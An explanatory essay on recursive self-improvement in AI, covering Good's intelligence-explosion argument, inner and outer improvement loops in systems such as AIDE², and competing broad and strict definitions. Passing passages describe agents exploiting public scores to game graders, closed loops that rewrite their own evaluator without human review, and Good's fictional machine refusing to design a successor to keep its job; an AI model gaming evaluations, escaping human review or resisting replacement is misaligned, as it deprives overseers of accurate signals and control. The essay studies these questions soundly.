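# Whether AI Systems That Do AI Research Are Improving Themselves Recursively, and What "Outer Loop" Self-Improvement Means

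## The argument that AI research by AI leads to recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) helps make a better AI, which then contributes more to making the next one. The idea dates from around 1960, when no machine could do this. AI systems now write code, run experiments and produce research findings, some of them about AI itself. Researchers, companies and journalists disagree about whether self-improvement has begun if an AI produces research that advances a field.

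People disagree partly about facts, such as whether the research produces a better AI and whether that AI is better at research, and partly because they use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things.

### Good's argument

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine should be able to design an even better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under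 control. He had sketched the idea in 1959 in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that an explosion would "clearly" occur once a good enough machine began designing a better one.

The claim that the first machine could design a better second one is fairly secure, but the claim that an explosion would follow is less so. The argument doesn't establish how much better the second machine would be, how long it would take to build, or whether the third would improve on the second by as much. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on, every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. The philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" (2010), quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), is meant to exclude such cases. It holds that increases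 in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether that is true of real AI research is an empirical question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models the process, rejects Good's "unquestionably" because the explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find or if another input, such as computing power, limits progress.

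Good's paper also contains the beginnings of the later dispute over terms. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. He therefore considered both a machine that designs its successor and a machine that alters itself. He also expected that, before the intelligence explosion, there would be a period in which the best intellectual work came from people and machines in very close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. Much of the present dispute is about whether that partnership already counts as recursive self-improvement.

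### The modern version in five steps

Good's machine is excellent at research by definition. Present AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so an argument that begins with them has to establish separately what Good could assume. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. An AI produces useful research.
2. The research is about AI, or helps with the building of AI.
3. A developer adopts it in a successor model, meaning the next model that the developer trains.
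4. The successor is better at research, and not only at other tasks.
5. The successor's research goes through the same steps, and the gains do not fade from one round to the next.

A recent result in geometry meets the first condition but not the second. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about this problem. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reported the reactions of mathematicians whom OpenAI had given early access. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the solution a milestone in AI mathematics, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first autonomous result by an AI that he found exciting in itself. The result is useful research, but OpenAI could train its next model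 in the same way whether the conjecture were true or false. The skill behind the proof might well carry over to AI research. If so, the proof is evidence of what the model can do, but the contribution to a better AI would still have to come from other work.

A faster method of training AI models, by contrast, lets a developer produce the same model with less computing power, or a better model with the same amount. The gains from such methods add up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. An AI that found such a method would meet the second condition as well as the first.

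With each release, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Favaro and Clark warn against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up, since it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has. The test measures skill at AI work that could help a successor, but it doesn't measure how much help any actual successor received.

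The later steps can fail too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that more research output may not yield better systems, and that a system with better scores on general tasks may be no better at the particular research activities that limit progress. If a successor drafted contracts more reliably but designed experiments no better, the argument would fail at the fourth step. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a difference between "narrow" capabilities, which matter for improving AI, and "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. They also take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly become better at improving AI while most of the economy changed little. The narrow capabilities may themselves be too narrow, because if AI systems became superb at a few kinds of optimisation but stayed poor at the rest of AI research, the rest would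 limit the pace of progress.

### How developers make a model, and where AI can enter

How research findings get into a successor model depends on how developers make models. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units in many layers. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights hold what the model has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer feeds the network very large amounts of data, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This process, from start to finish, is called a training run. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars in data, specialised labour and computing power. After the main run, developers improve the model further with techniques they call post-training. Since early 2025, a growing share of progress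 has come from post-training and from letting models use more computation when people use them, and a smaller share from making models larger.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training until the developer trains the model again, so a model that discovers a better training method does not itself become better as a result.

Producing a new model involves a lot of work besides the training run. Researchers test ideas in experiments, often on small models, before they risk an expensive run. They collect and select data. They run evaluations, which are sets of tests that measure what a model can do. They also build a harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that let it act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with little supervision. All the work that goes into producing a new model is called AI research and development. Favaro and Clark divide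 it into engineering, which covers writing code, building infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which covers choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next.

AI can help at nearly all of these points, for example by writing training code, preparing data, running experiments or looking for faults in a model's answers. Favaro and Clark report that Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

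Where an improvement enters the system affects what improves and when. A better training method changes the weights only when the developer runs training again, while a better harness takes effect at once and leaves the weights unchanged. The article *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that worked for 17 hours on the harness around a model named Kimi K3, at a cost of about $50 in computing power. The agent ran the tests, looked at the failures, changed one part and tested again. Engineers call this kind of process, which changes a system between rounds of its ordinary work, an outer loop. The model went from solving 69 of 89 tasks to solving 79, with better handling of retries and repetitive loops. The system improved on that set of tasks, but there is no evidence that it became better at finding the next change, as the fifth step of the argument requires.

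### What people mean by the term

Two people who agree on all of these facts could still disagree about whether a given case is recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, an economist at METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, has collected dated definitions of this and related terms from 1965 to 2026. Most of the terms appear only once, which suggests that writers in this field prefer coining a term to borrowing one. Cunningham and colleagues could not establish with certainty where "recursive self-improvement" comes from, but they credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with making it popular, and plausibly with coining it in 2001, as an extension of Good's argument. It is among the few terms that caught on, though its meaning has changed over time.

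In the 2000s, writers usually pictured recursive self-improvement as a single system working on itself. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 of a "seed AI" designed for self-understanding and self-modification, and thought that true recursive self-improvement would appear only after such a system had acquired significant general intelligence. In the same year, Steve Omohundro described a self-improving AI as one that understands its own behaviour and makes changes to itself. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described recursive self-improvement as a process in which an early version of an AI designs an improved version of itself. He treated an intelligence explosion as a possible result if the process continued long enough, not as part of the definition.

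More recent writers tend to think about AI companies and their successive models. Favaro and Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and add that "we are not there yet". In his own newsletter that same month, Clark described both a "maximalist" version, which matches that definition, and a "prosaic" version, in which people remain part of the process and the productivity of the AI companies themselves speeds up in a compounding way.

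Under these definitions, the same case can count as recursive self-improvement or not. Engineers at AI companies use the current model to help write the code for the next. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint in September 2026 that this has gone on for years and that, on a more grounded view, a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for a while. Favaro and Clark describe the same practice in a much more advanced state, but hold that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Measurement would not settle the difference, because they and Thickstun could agree on everything that happens inside the companies. In a note on the economists' paper, METR (2026) attributes much confusion to such differences and explains that the economists stopped using the term for technical purposes and focused on the strength of the feedback instead.

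Most uses of the term "recursive self-improvement" rely on one of four tests. The any-feedback test requires only that an AI's work help produce a better AI, however much people also contribute. The full-autonomy test requires that AI be able to design and develop its successor without people. The self-modification test requires that the system rewrite its own workings. The self-sustaining-gains test requires that progress keep accelerating from its own feedback, without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power.

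Only two of the tests depend on how far a case gets through the five steps. An AI passes the any-feedback test once a developer has adopted its work and the successor is better as a result. The test for self-sustaining gains requires the whole cycle, with returns large enough to outweigh whatever makes further progress harder. The autonomy test concerns who carries out the steps, and the self-modification test concerns what the steps change.

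Autonomy and feedback also come in degrees. Loop closure is the share of the improvement cycle that runs without people, and feedback strength is how much a gain in AI capability raises the rate of later gains. Neither determines the other, since a company could automate every stage of the work with AI and still see progress slow as good ideas ran out, or keep people in charge of every important decision and still find that each model sped up development of the next.

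## What inner and outer loops of improvement are

An agent that tries to make a program run faster usually works by trial and error. It writes a changed version of the program, measures how long it takes to run, and then writes another, keeping the best version so far. This cycle is an inner loop. Only the program changes, while the agent's model weights and the code and instructions in its harness stay the same.

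An outer loop is a second process that runs around the inner loop. It changes part of the agent, runs the changed agent on a set of programs, and keeps the change if the agent finds better programs than before. It is slower because each step takes at least one full run of the inner loop. The work on the harness around Kimi K3 used an outer loop.

### Better answers and better searching

An agent can improve programs without getting better at improving them. Suppose it gets 20 attempts at each program, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success takes 10 seconds off the program's running time. If a program takes 100 seconds to run, the agent will typically succeed twice and bring it down to 80. It could do the same for a hundred such programs and still succeed on only one attempt in ten.

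Now suppose an outer loop tries ten rewrites of the agent. Nine don't help, but the tenth makes the agent keep notes on failed ideas, which raises its success rate to one attempt in five. On another 100-second program, the new agent succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts and gets the time down to 60 seconds. It reaches 80 seconds in 10 attempts, while the old agent needed 20. The outer loop has made the agent find improvements faster, and that gain carries over to every later program of the same kind.

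The old agent could also have reached 60 seconds with 40 attempts, so a comparison between two agents means little unless both have the same budget. The example also doesn't show whether the outer loop itself has improved. It took ten rewrites to find a useful one, and there is no reason yet to think the next useful one will take fewer.

### The two-level formulation

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, give the two loops an exact form. They work at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, and their system, AIDE², rewrites the harness of such an agent while the underlying models stay fixed. In slightly simplified notation, let *a* be the agent, x₀ the program it starts from, and x₁, x₂ and so on its attempts. The inner loop is then:

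xᵢ = a(x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁; pub(x₀), …, pub(xᵢ₋₁))

The agent looks at all earlier attempts and their public scores, then produces the next attempt. The public score, pub(x), is the measurement the agent can see while it works. The agent repeats this until it has spent a fixed sum of money, which covers both using the model and running the attempts. It then submits one attempt that it chooses.

The agent does this on *n* tasks and hands in the solutions y₁ to yₙ. Its grade is the average of their private scores, which come from data that the agent never sees:

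g(a) = [priv(y₁) + … + priv(yₙ)] / n

The outer loop has the same shape as the inner one:

aₖ = A(a₀, …, aₖ₋₁; g(a₀), …, g(aₖ₋₁))

Here *A* is a second agent that reads the earlier agents and their grades, then writes the next agent. Agents replace programs, and grades replace public scores. This works because a harness is code, so an agent that can improve code can in principle improve an agent. In practice, *A* edits the best agent so far, and the edited version replaces that agent only if its grade is higher.

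Separating the public and private scores keeps the inner agent from directly optimising the criterion that the outer loop uses to select agents, as Srikanth and colleagues put it. For example, the task might be to train a small model that predicts house prices, with its accuracy on a thousand houses as the public score. The agent can test against those houses repeatedly. After enough attempts, some version will do well on them by luck, or because it has picked up quirks of those houses, without predicting prices any better in general. An outer loop that selected agents by the public score would favour agents that are good at exploiting the thousand houses. If the private score uses different houses, such an agent gains nothing from the exploit, because its solution will do poorly on the new houses.

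This protection works at only one level. The outer agent does see the grades, and it proposed 99 rewrites in the main run, so it could still settle on an agent that happens to suit the tasks used for grading. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the resulting agents on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. Luck can also affect the grades, because an agent's search may go well by chance and the scoring of its solution may be noisy. If a worse agent gets a lucky grade, it becomes the starting point for the rewrites that follow.

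The outer agent can rewrite how the inner agent chooses which attempt to build on, how it organises its memory, and which solution it hands in, but it cannot change the outer loop's rule for choosing among agents, which is always to take the highest grade. Every agent also has the same budget for a given task, so a rewrite cannot win just by using a larger budget, as the old agent with 40 attempts would have done in the invented example.

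Two-level schemes like this are older than language-model agents and come from meta-learning, the study of learning procedures that improve with experience across many tasks. Meta-learning researchers have used an outer process to find good starting weights for a network, good training settings, or the rule for adjusting the weights during training. They judge each by how well the network performs after the inner process has trained it. AIDE² applies the same idea to an agent's code.

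### Four things an outer loop can change

The phrase "outer loop" describes a process's position but not what the process changes. Writers on self-improvement use or could use it for at least four processes with very different consequences.

The mildest kind of outer loop changes only an answer. *AREX* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of agents for "deep research", or answering questions that require a long search through many sources. In the inner loop, the agent searches, reads, and drafts an answer with supporting evidence and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The outer loop accepts the answer if the score reaches a set threshold. If the score is too low but the search found something useful, the outer loop keeps the reliable findings and sends the agent back with a narrower task, such as checking one unsupported claim. Otherwise it discards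 the search and starts again from the original question. If no answer reaches the threshold within a maximum number of rounds, the agent returns the one with the highest score.

The approach makes sense because checking an answer against a list of conditions is often much easier than finding one that meets them all. The AREX team calls its agents recursively self-improving, and the process is recursive in a sense, since each round works on the result of the previous one. But the developers trained the model beforehand, and neither its weights nor its harness changes while it answers, so the next user's question goes to the same system. In the invented example, AREX's process corresponds to a more elaborate way of cutting a program's running time from 100 seconds to 80.

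A change to the harness is different because it lasts. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) illustrates this with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested repairs. A reminder to test the current repair affects only that submission. If the agent instead adds an instruction to its own prompt to run tests before every submission, its later work changes too, even though the weights remain fixed. AIDE² and the Kimi K3 agent both make lasting changes of this kind, which are quick and fairly cheap to try. AIDE² completed its 99 rewrites in eight days, about one every two hours.

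An outer loop can also change the weights by retraining the model. The inner loop is then the training process, and the outer loop selects the data or method to use next. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) describes one such system, A-Evolve-Training. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques on a language model with 30 billion weights, used the results of each round to plan the next, and modestly raised the model's scores. Changing the weights can give a model abilities that rewording its instructions cannot, but every step requires a training run.

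The widest process is the whole development cycle, from one model to its successor. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement at this level, as AI helping with its own research and development so that the resulting systems can help even more. AI may improve code, model designs, computer chips or manufacturing, and gains may also come from the data that AI systems produce or from the way many of them divide up work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models an entire research and development system instead of a single agent. Its model includes a delay before an improvement in capability speeds up research, and it allows for part of the potential gain to be lost in the process.

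Calling this cycle an outer loop extends the technical usage. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of self-improving robots that come fairly close to this broader sense, describing a slow outer loop around changes to a robot's memory, tasks, body and model. But in AIDE², one identifiable agent proposes the changes, which are graded by a single number and decided on by a fixed rule. At an AI company, many people and AI systems propose changes, weigh dozens of evaluations against cost and commercial need, and may change their minds about what counts as better. The extension is still helpful because it lets us ask of a company, as we would of an agent, whether whatever runs the loop is improving as well.

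### When an outer loop is recursive

Whether a loop is "outer" depends on which level one counts from. One of the three kinds of task used to grade AIDE² is harness engineering, in which the inner agent improves the prompts and feedback loops of another agent. Relative to that agent, AIDE²'s inner loop is an outer loop, and AIDE²'s outer loop is a third level. The company's development cycle would be a fourth. *Dalek* (2026), which compares several self-improving agents, similarly observes that the answer to "who changes whom" shifts at each level.

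The same holds for components such as a world model, which is a learned simulation of a robot's surroundings. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a classification of self-improvement in robotics, counts a world model as part of the robot if the robot plans with it while doing a task. If the model is only a practice environment during training, the paper counts it as part of the machinery that improves the robot.

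A process with an outer loop, or even several, is recursive in a strong sense only if the gains reach whatever runs the outer loop. In the invented example, the original outer loop needed ten rewrites to find a useful one. If the agent running it never changes, and useful rewrites remain about equally hard to find, it will keep producing better agents at about the same rate of ten rewrites per gain. If the improved agent instead takes over the outer loop and finds the next useful rewrite after five tries, the process of improvement has itself improved. Progress still might not accelerate, since later rewrites may be harder to find or worth less, but without this feedback the system can't speed itself up.

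*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction using terms from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In weak recursive self-improvement, a system gets better within a fixed method of improving. In strong recursive self-improvement, the method gets better too. According to the paper, weak self-improvement "inevitably" runs into diminishing returns. That seems right in the long run, but a fixed method with a great deal left to find could produce useful gains for years.

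A loop that improves a system by a fixed method can easily be mistaken for one that also improves the method. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call the procedure that proposes changes the "improver". They note that a loop with a fixed improver can produce a better final system, add gains round after round, and do so again when rerun from the start. To show that the improver itself has become better, they ask for a "swap test", in which the experimenter gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compares the systems they produce. Of the 26 studies they examined that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier with a later improver from identical starting points on equal budgets.

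AIDE² shows why the test is needed. Srikanth and colleagues call their loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next step edits. But the agent doing the editing, *A*, was developed by Weco's staff and stayed the same throughout the main run. It also ran on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, than the agents it rewrote, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The improvements therefore accumulated only in the agents being rewritten, not in *A*.

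Srikanth and colleagues recognise this, and they ran a separate experiment, the ignition test, to find out what would happen if the gains did reach it. They put one of the improved agents in the role of *A* and compared it with the human-made agent in the same role, starting both from the same inner agent. This is in effect a swap test, and with three runs for each it was inconclusive. There was some reason to expect a positive result, because harness engineering is part of the grade and resembles what *A* does. But the grade is an average over a mixture of tasks, so an agent could raise it without getting better at harness engineering.

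Bai and colleagues use the term "recursive self-improvement", but they are unusually explicit about the limits of their own loop. In their system, a strong model writes a program for a simulated robot to carry out a task, observes how the program fails, and repairs it. Each version of the program builds on the last, but the model's weights, prompts, tools and working methods stay fixed. The paper describes the recursion as "over the artifact, not over the author".

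Gains could reach the top loop in several ways. One is promotion, as in the ignition test. Another is to use a single program as both the improver and the program being improved, an idea that belongs to the view that a system must rewrite its own workings. In STOP, one of the systems that *Dalek* discusses, an improver first improves other programs and then receives its own code to improve. A third way is to add another loop. MetaSkill-Evolve, a system that Bai and colleagues mention, revises an agent's skills in a fast loop and revises the skill of revising them in a slower one. This only moves the problem up a level, because something still has to run the slower loop.

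In the development cycle, the gains reach the outer loop when an AI company's staff start using the new model in their work. Anthropic says its staff wrote all their code themselves in 2021–2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and later began using agents that write and edit entire files. This outer loop consists partly of people, who do not improve with each release as the model does. How much a model's improvement speeds up research will depend on how much of the work that limits the pace of research the model can take over.

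### Two ways of classifying self-improving systems

The literature has grown so fast that researchers have begun to sort it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a different group from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, of which 74% appeared in 2026. They complain that the usual vocabulary of "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" hides large differences in ambition. Their alternative has two axes. The first is what the system improves:

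| What improves | Typical methods | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| The system's behaviour in use | Revising answers, changing the harness, updating weights during a session | 393 |
| Its weights, in a training phase | Learning from data, rewards or practice tasks that the system generates | 340 |
| Its evaluator | Building better automatic judges, checkers and scoring guides | 318 |
| AI research itself | Proposing hypotheses, running experiments, discovering algorithms | 139 |
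| None of these (theory, limits and safety) | Analysis of the other four | 60 |

These categories do not match the four kinds of outer loop above. AREX and AIDE²'s harness changes would both fall under behaviour in use, although AREX's improvement disappears once the question is answered and AIDE²'s stays. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge this difference and arrange the methods in that category by how long their effects last. They also give evaluators their own category, arguing that every improvement loop depends on some signal of what counts as better, and that loops work best where this signal is most reliable, as in mathematics and code.

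The second axis is loop closure, which depends on who or what checks the improvements. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop system, an automatic signal checks the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies changes without human review. Nearly all the papers fall in the human-on-the-loop group. Closed loops are rare in all four technical categories, and rarest in AI research itself. Chen, Wang and Qu consider the most consequential kind to be a closed loop that rewrites its own evaluator, and so its own definition of "better".

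The paper counts are only a rough guide to activity. The papers were classified by keyword rules applied to their titles and abstracts, with corrections by one person. About one in seven of the 379 papers added in a second search were off topic. The counts also leave out unpublished work inside AI companies, which are likely to have the most advanced systems.

Chen, Wang and Qu's survey separates bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external standard. But the machinery of improvement can change while the external standard stays fixed. This would have happened if the ignition test had succeeded and Weco had kept promoting each better agent to the role of *A* while its staff left the grading unchanged. That loop would be recursive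 in the sense that matters for acceleration, but it would fit neither of the survey's categories.

The other classification has five levels. Yi Duan and colleagues, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, proposed it in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026), an AI at the first level follows improvement procedures designed by human engineers. At the second, it chooses how to improve itself. At the third and fourth levels, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after its release. At the fifth, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. Duan and colleagues also require that improvements last beyond a single task and that successor systems inherit them, which would exclude AREX.

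Only the fifth level clearly describes an outer loop that improves the system running it. The lower levels differ mostly in how many decisions the system makes instead of people. Bai and colleagues place their robot programs at the first three levels and expressly not at the fifth, which is consistent with their acknowledgment that the system that writes those programs never improves.

The steps may not come in order, as a single ladder suggests they do. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats loop closure as one of several dimensions that need not increase together. A system could refine its own method of improvement, as the top level requires, while people still chose every task it practised on. Progress through the levels may also be faster in some fields than in others. CNA reports that Duan and colleagues see a fairly clear path in software engineering and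 a much harder one in robotics and scientific discovery. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

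## How much human involvement the definition allows

People at AI companies still run much of the outer loop. They choose research directions, review code and decide when to train the next model. Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on how much of this work the definition requires AI to take over. The broad definition requires hardly any, because any help from an AI in making a better AI is enough. The strict definition requires AI to be able to do all of it.

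### The broad definition

METR attributes the broad definition to Karpathy, Patel, Musk and the online forum LessWrong, without quoting them. Cunningham's longer survey has no entry for any of the three people. Musk's and Karpathy's statements elsewhere fit the definition only loosely.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March 2026 that "every successive model is built by the one before it" and that people were gradually becoming less involved. According to Mint, he also said that the process was not yet fully automated, but might be by the end of the year and would be by 2027 at the latest. It is unclear from these remarks how automated the process would have to be before he called it recursive self-improvement.

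Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, runs a project called autoresearch, in which AI agents look for better ways to train a small language model about the size of GPT-2. TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026) quotes Karpathy saying in March that it was not "novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)". Fortune (2026) wrote that the project was not quite recursive self-improvement, because the agent was refining another model's training rather than its own. This objection is about which AI gets improved, not how much people contributed. Autoresearch qualifies only if the definition allows any AI to help improve any other, without requiring the gains to return to the system that produced them.

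Companies tend to treat recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. OpenAI wrote that it sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", as quoted in DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*. Mint reports that in September 2026 the company also admitted it had not yet found a safe route to "aligned, full RSI". OpenAI thus seems to see a scale on which present systems have made a start. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, likewise told a podcast that "it's a continuum", but added that what people usually mean by the term would be a further level of acceleration that has not arrived.

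If recursive self-improvement is a continuum, there is a good argument for the broad definition. AI has taken over the work gradually, with no clear moment when helping became self-improving. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some people regard it as an early, partial case because it writes most of the code used to improve it. The commenter writes that the loop is clearly incomplete but the AI is speeding up its own advancement, and that it's unclear how small the human role must become before the case fully counts. If any cut-off would be arbitrary, it is reasonable to use the term for the whole process and state the degree of human involvement separately.

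There is also a practical reason to use the term for early forms. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, the part of Anthropic that studies AI's effects on society, argues in *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026) that the best way to start work on the implications of recursive self-improvement is to say openly that some basic, preliminary forms of it have begun. People who reserve the term for the end of the process have no name for the earlier stages and may start preparing too late.

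### The strict definition

The strict definition also has prominent supporters. The best-known version is Favaro and Clark's, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Richard Socher, an AI researcher, launched a company called Recursive Superintelligence in May 2026 whose explicit goal is recursive self-improvement. He told TechCrunch that coming up with research ideas, carrying them out and validating them would all be automatic. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told TechCrunch that AI companies are "just using AI for as much as they can". She considers that different from the classic definition "that there are no humans needed".

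These versions differ on whether AI must actually work without people or only be able to. Socher describes a process that runs without people. Favaro and Clark describe a system *capable* of working without them, and Toner's "needed" also concerns what AI could do. A company could have such a system and still require its staff to approve every step. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two conditions. They call AI research and development "automatable" when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Actual automation might come later, or never, because companies adopt the technology slowly or regulators insist on human staff. However, they paraphrase Favaro and Clark's definition as a technology that *has* fully automated its own improvement, although Favaro and Clark describe only the capability.

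The phrase "at the same cost" also matters, because a strict definition needs a standard of performance as well as of autonomy. Doris Xin, whose company Disarray builds machine-learning agents, told TechCrunch that "given infinite compute and infinite time horizon, we are already there". Nobody has infinite computing power, so her claim could be true even if present systems are useless in practice.

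Ajeya Cotra of METR has proposed three milestones that could supply one. Applied to AI research, they work like this:

- **Adequacy:** if all the people left, the AI systems could still make some progress, however slowly and painfully.
- **Parity:** removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed progress up.

Cotra wrote that she wouldn't be totally shocked if AI research had already reached adequacy, and that she expects it within a couple of years. If "no humans needed" means adequacy, an AI could meet the strict definition soon but make little difference, because a company would get far more done by keeping its researchers. If it means supremacy, an AI wouldn't meet the definition until people had become a net hindrance. Cotra thinks supremacy could follow parity within a year because parity would speed up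 progress so much. The gap between adequacy and parity could be much longer, and Favaro and Clark don't specify where in that gap their definition falls.

Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 there will more likely than not be an AI that people could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and that would then do so completely autonomously. This description requires the successor to be better, though producing it could still be slow and expensive.

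### Names for the two senses

Clark uses both senses. He estimates a 60% chance that what he calls the maximalist version, an AI that autonomously designs its successor, will exist by the end of 2028. He also says his evidence from inside Anthropic supports the view that what he calls the prosaic version, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies, has already started there, though he does not call that evidence conclusive. In his view, the biggest thing missing is any sign that AI systems are creative enough to produce ideas that change the direction of the field.

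In October 2025 he wrote that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'", but at the stage of AI that "improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* By June 2026 he was willing to call something short of full autonomy a form of recursive self-improvement. The technology had advanced in the meantime, but he had also broadened his use of the term.

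Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, proposed another pair of terms in November 2026 in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, where he says the views are his own. In *weak recursion*, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the equipment and materials for building more railways. In *strong recursion*, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. Ball believes this has never happened. He argues that even people don't do it, because each generation passes on its knowledge to the next but does not design better brains for its children.

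Strong recursion is close to Clark's maximalist version, but weak recursion is much broader than his prosaic one. Suppose each new model saves every researcher one hour a day, the same hour the previous model saved. AI then helps produce better AI, as iron helped produce better iron, but the speed-up does not compound. Ball would call this weak recursion, but Clark would have no reason to say that the prosaic version had started.

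Ball's terms are also easy to confuse with Yampolskiy's, which use "strong" and "weak" for a different contrast. Yampolskiy calls self-improvement strong if the method of improvement gets better too. An AI that trained its successor alone by a fixed recipe would be strong in Ball's sense and weak in Yampolskiy's. A company whose staff and models together kept finding better ways to do research would be the reverse. The opening post of the LessWrong thread adds to the confusion by using "easy RSI" for AI researchers replacing human ones, which is roughly what Clark calls maximalist, and "hard" for a system that alters itself.

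The non-profit research organisation RAND addresses the same problem for policymakers in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, which introduces a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that AI systems are already automating significant parts of AI research, and that several leading companies report that AI generates most of their new code. But no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The strict definition has therefore not been met on the public evidence, although companies may have undisclosed systems.

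RAND's summary shows how easily the two senses can be confused. It describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems "contributing to their own improvement", which sounds like the broad definition, and warns of what could follow if they begin to do so. But a few lines earlier, it says that AI is "already helping build better AI". Under the broad definition, that means recursive self-improvement has already begun.

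### Whether the broad definition includes too much

If any feedback were enough, iron and railways would count as recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues object that such a definition could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Computing has closer examples. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions that a machine can run, and programmers often use a compiler to translate the code of its own next version. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on existing chips. In both cases a technology helps produce a better version of itself, but few people would say that recursive self-improvement began with either.

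Toner uses the history of programming to make a similar point. Programmers moved from machine language to assembly language and then to compiled languages, getting further from the workings of the computer each time. But a person was still, in her words, "in some intuitive sense, running the show". Engineers who describe a program to an agent in English may have taken another step in that direction.

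A defender of the broad definition can reply that AI differs from tools like compilers because it is general. A better compiler lets a programmer work faster, but its role doesn't expand to choosing which features to add or checking whether users like them. AI agents have taken on one part of the work after another. At Anthropic they can now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The same model can also review code and analyse experiments, so a single improvement to it may help at many points in the development of the next one.

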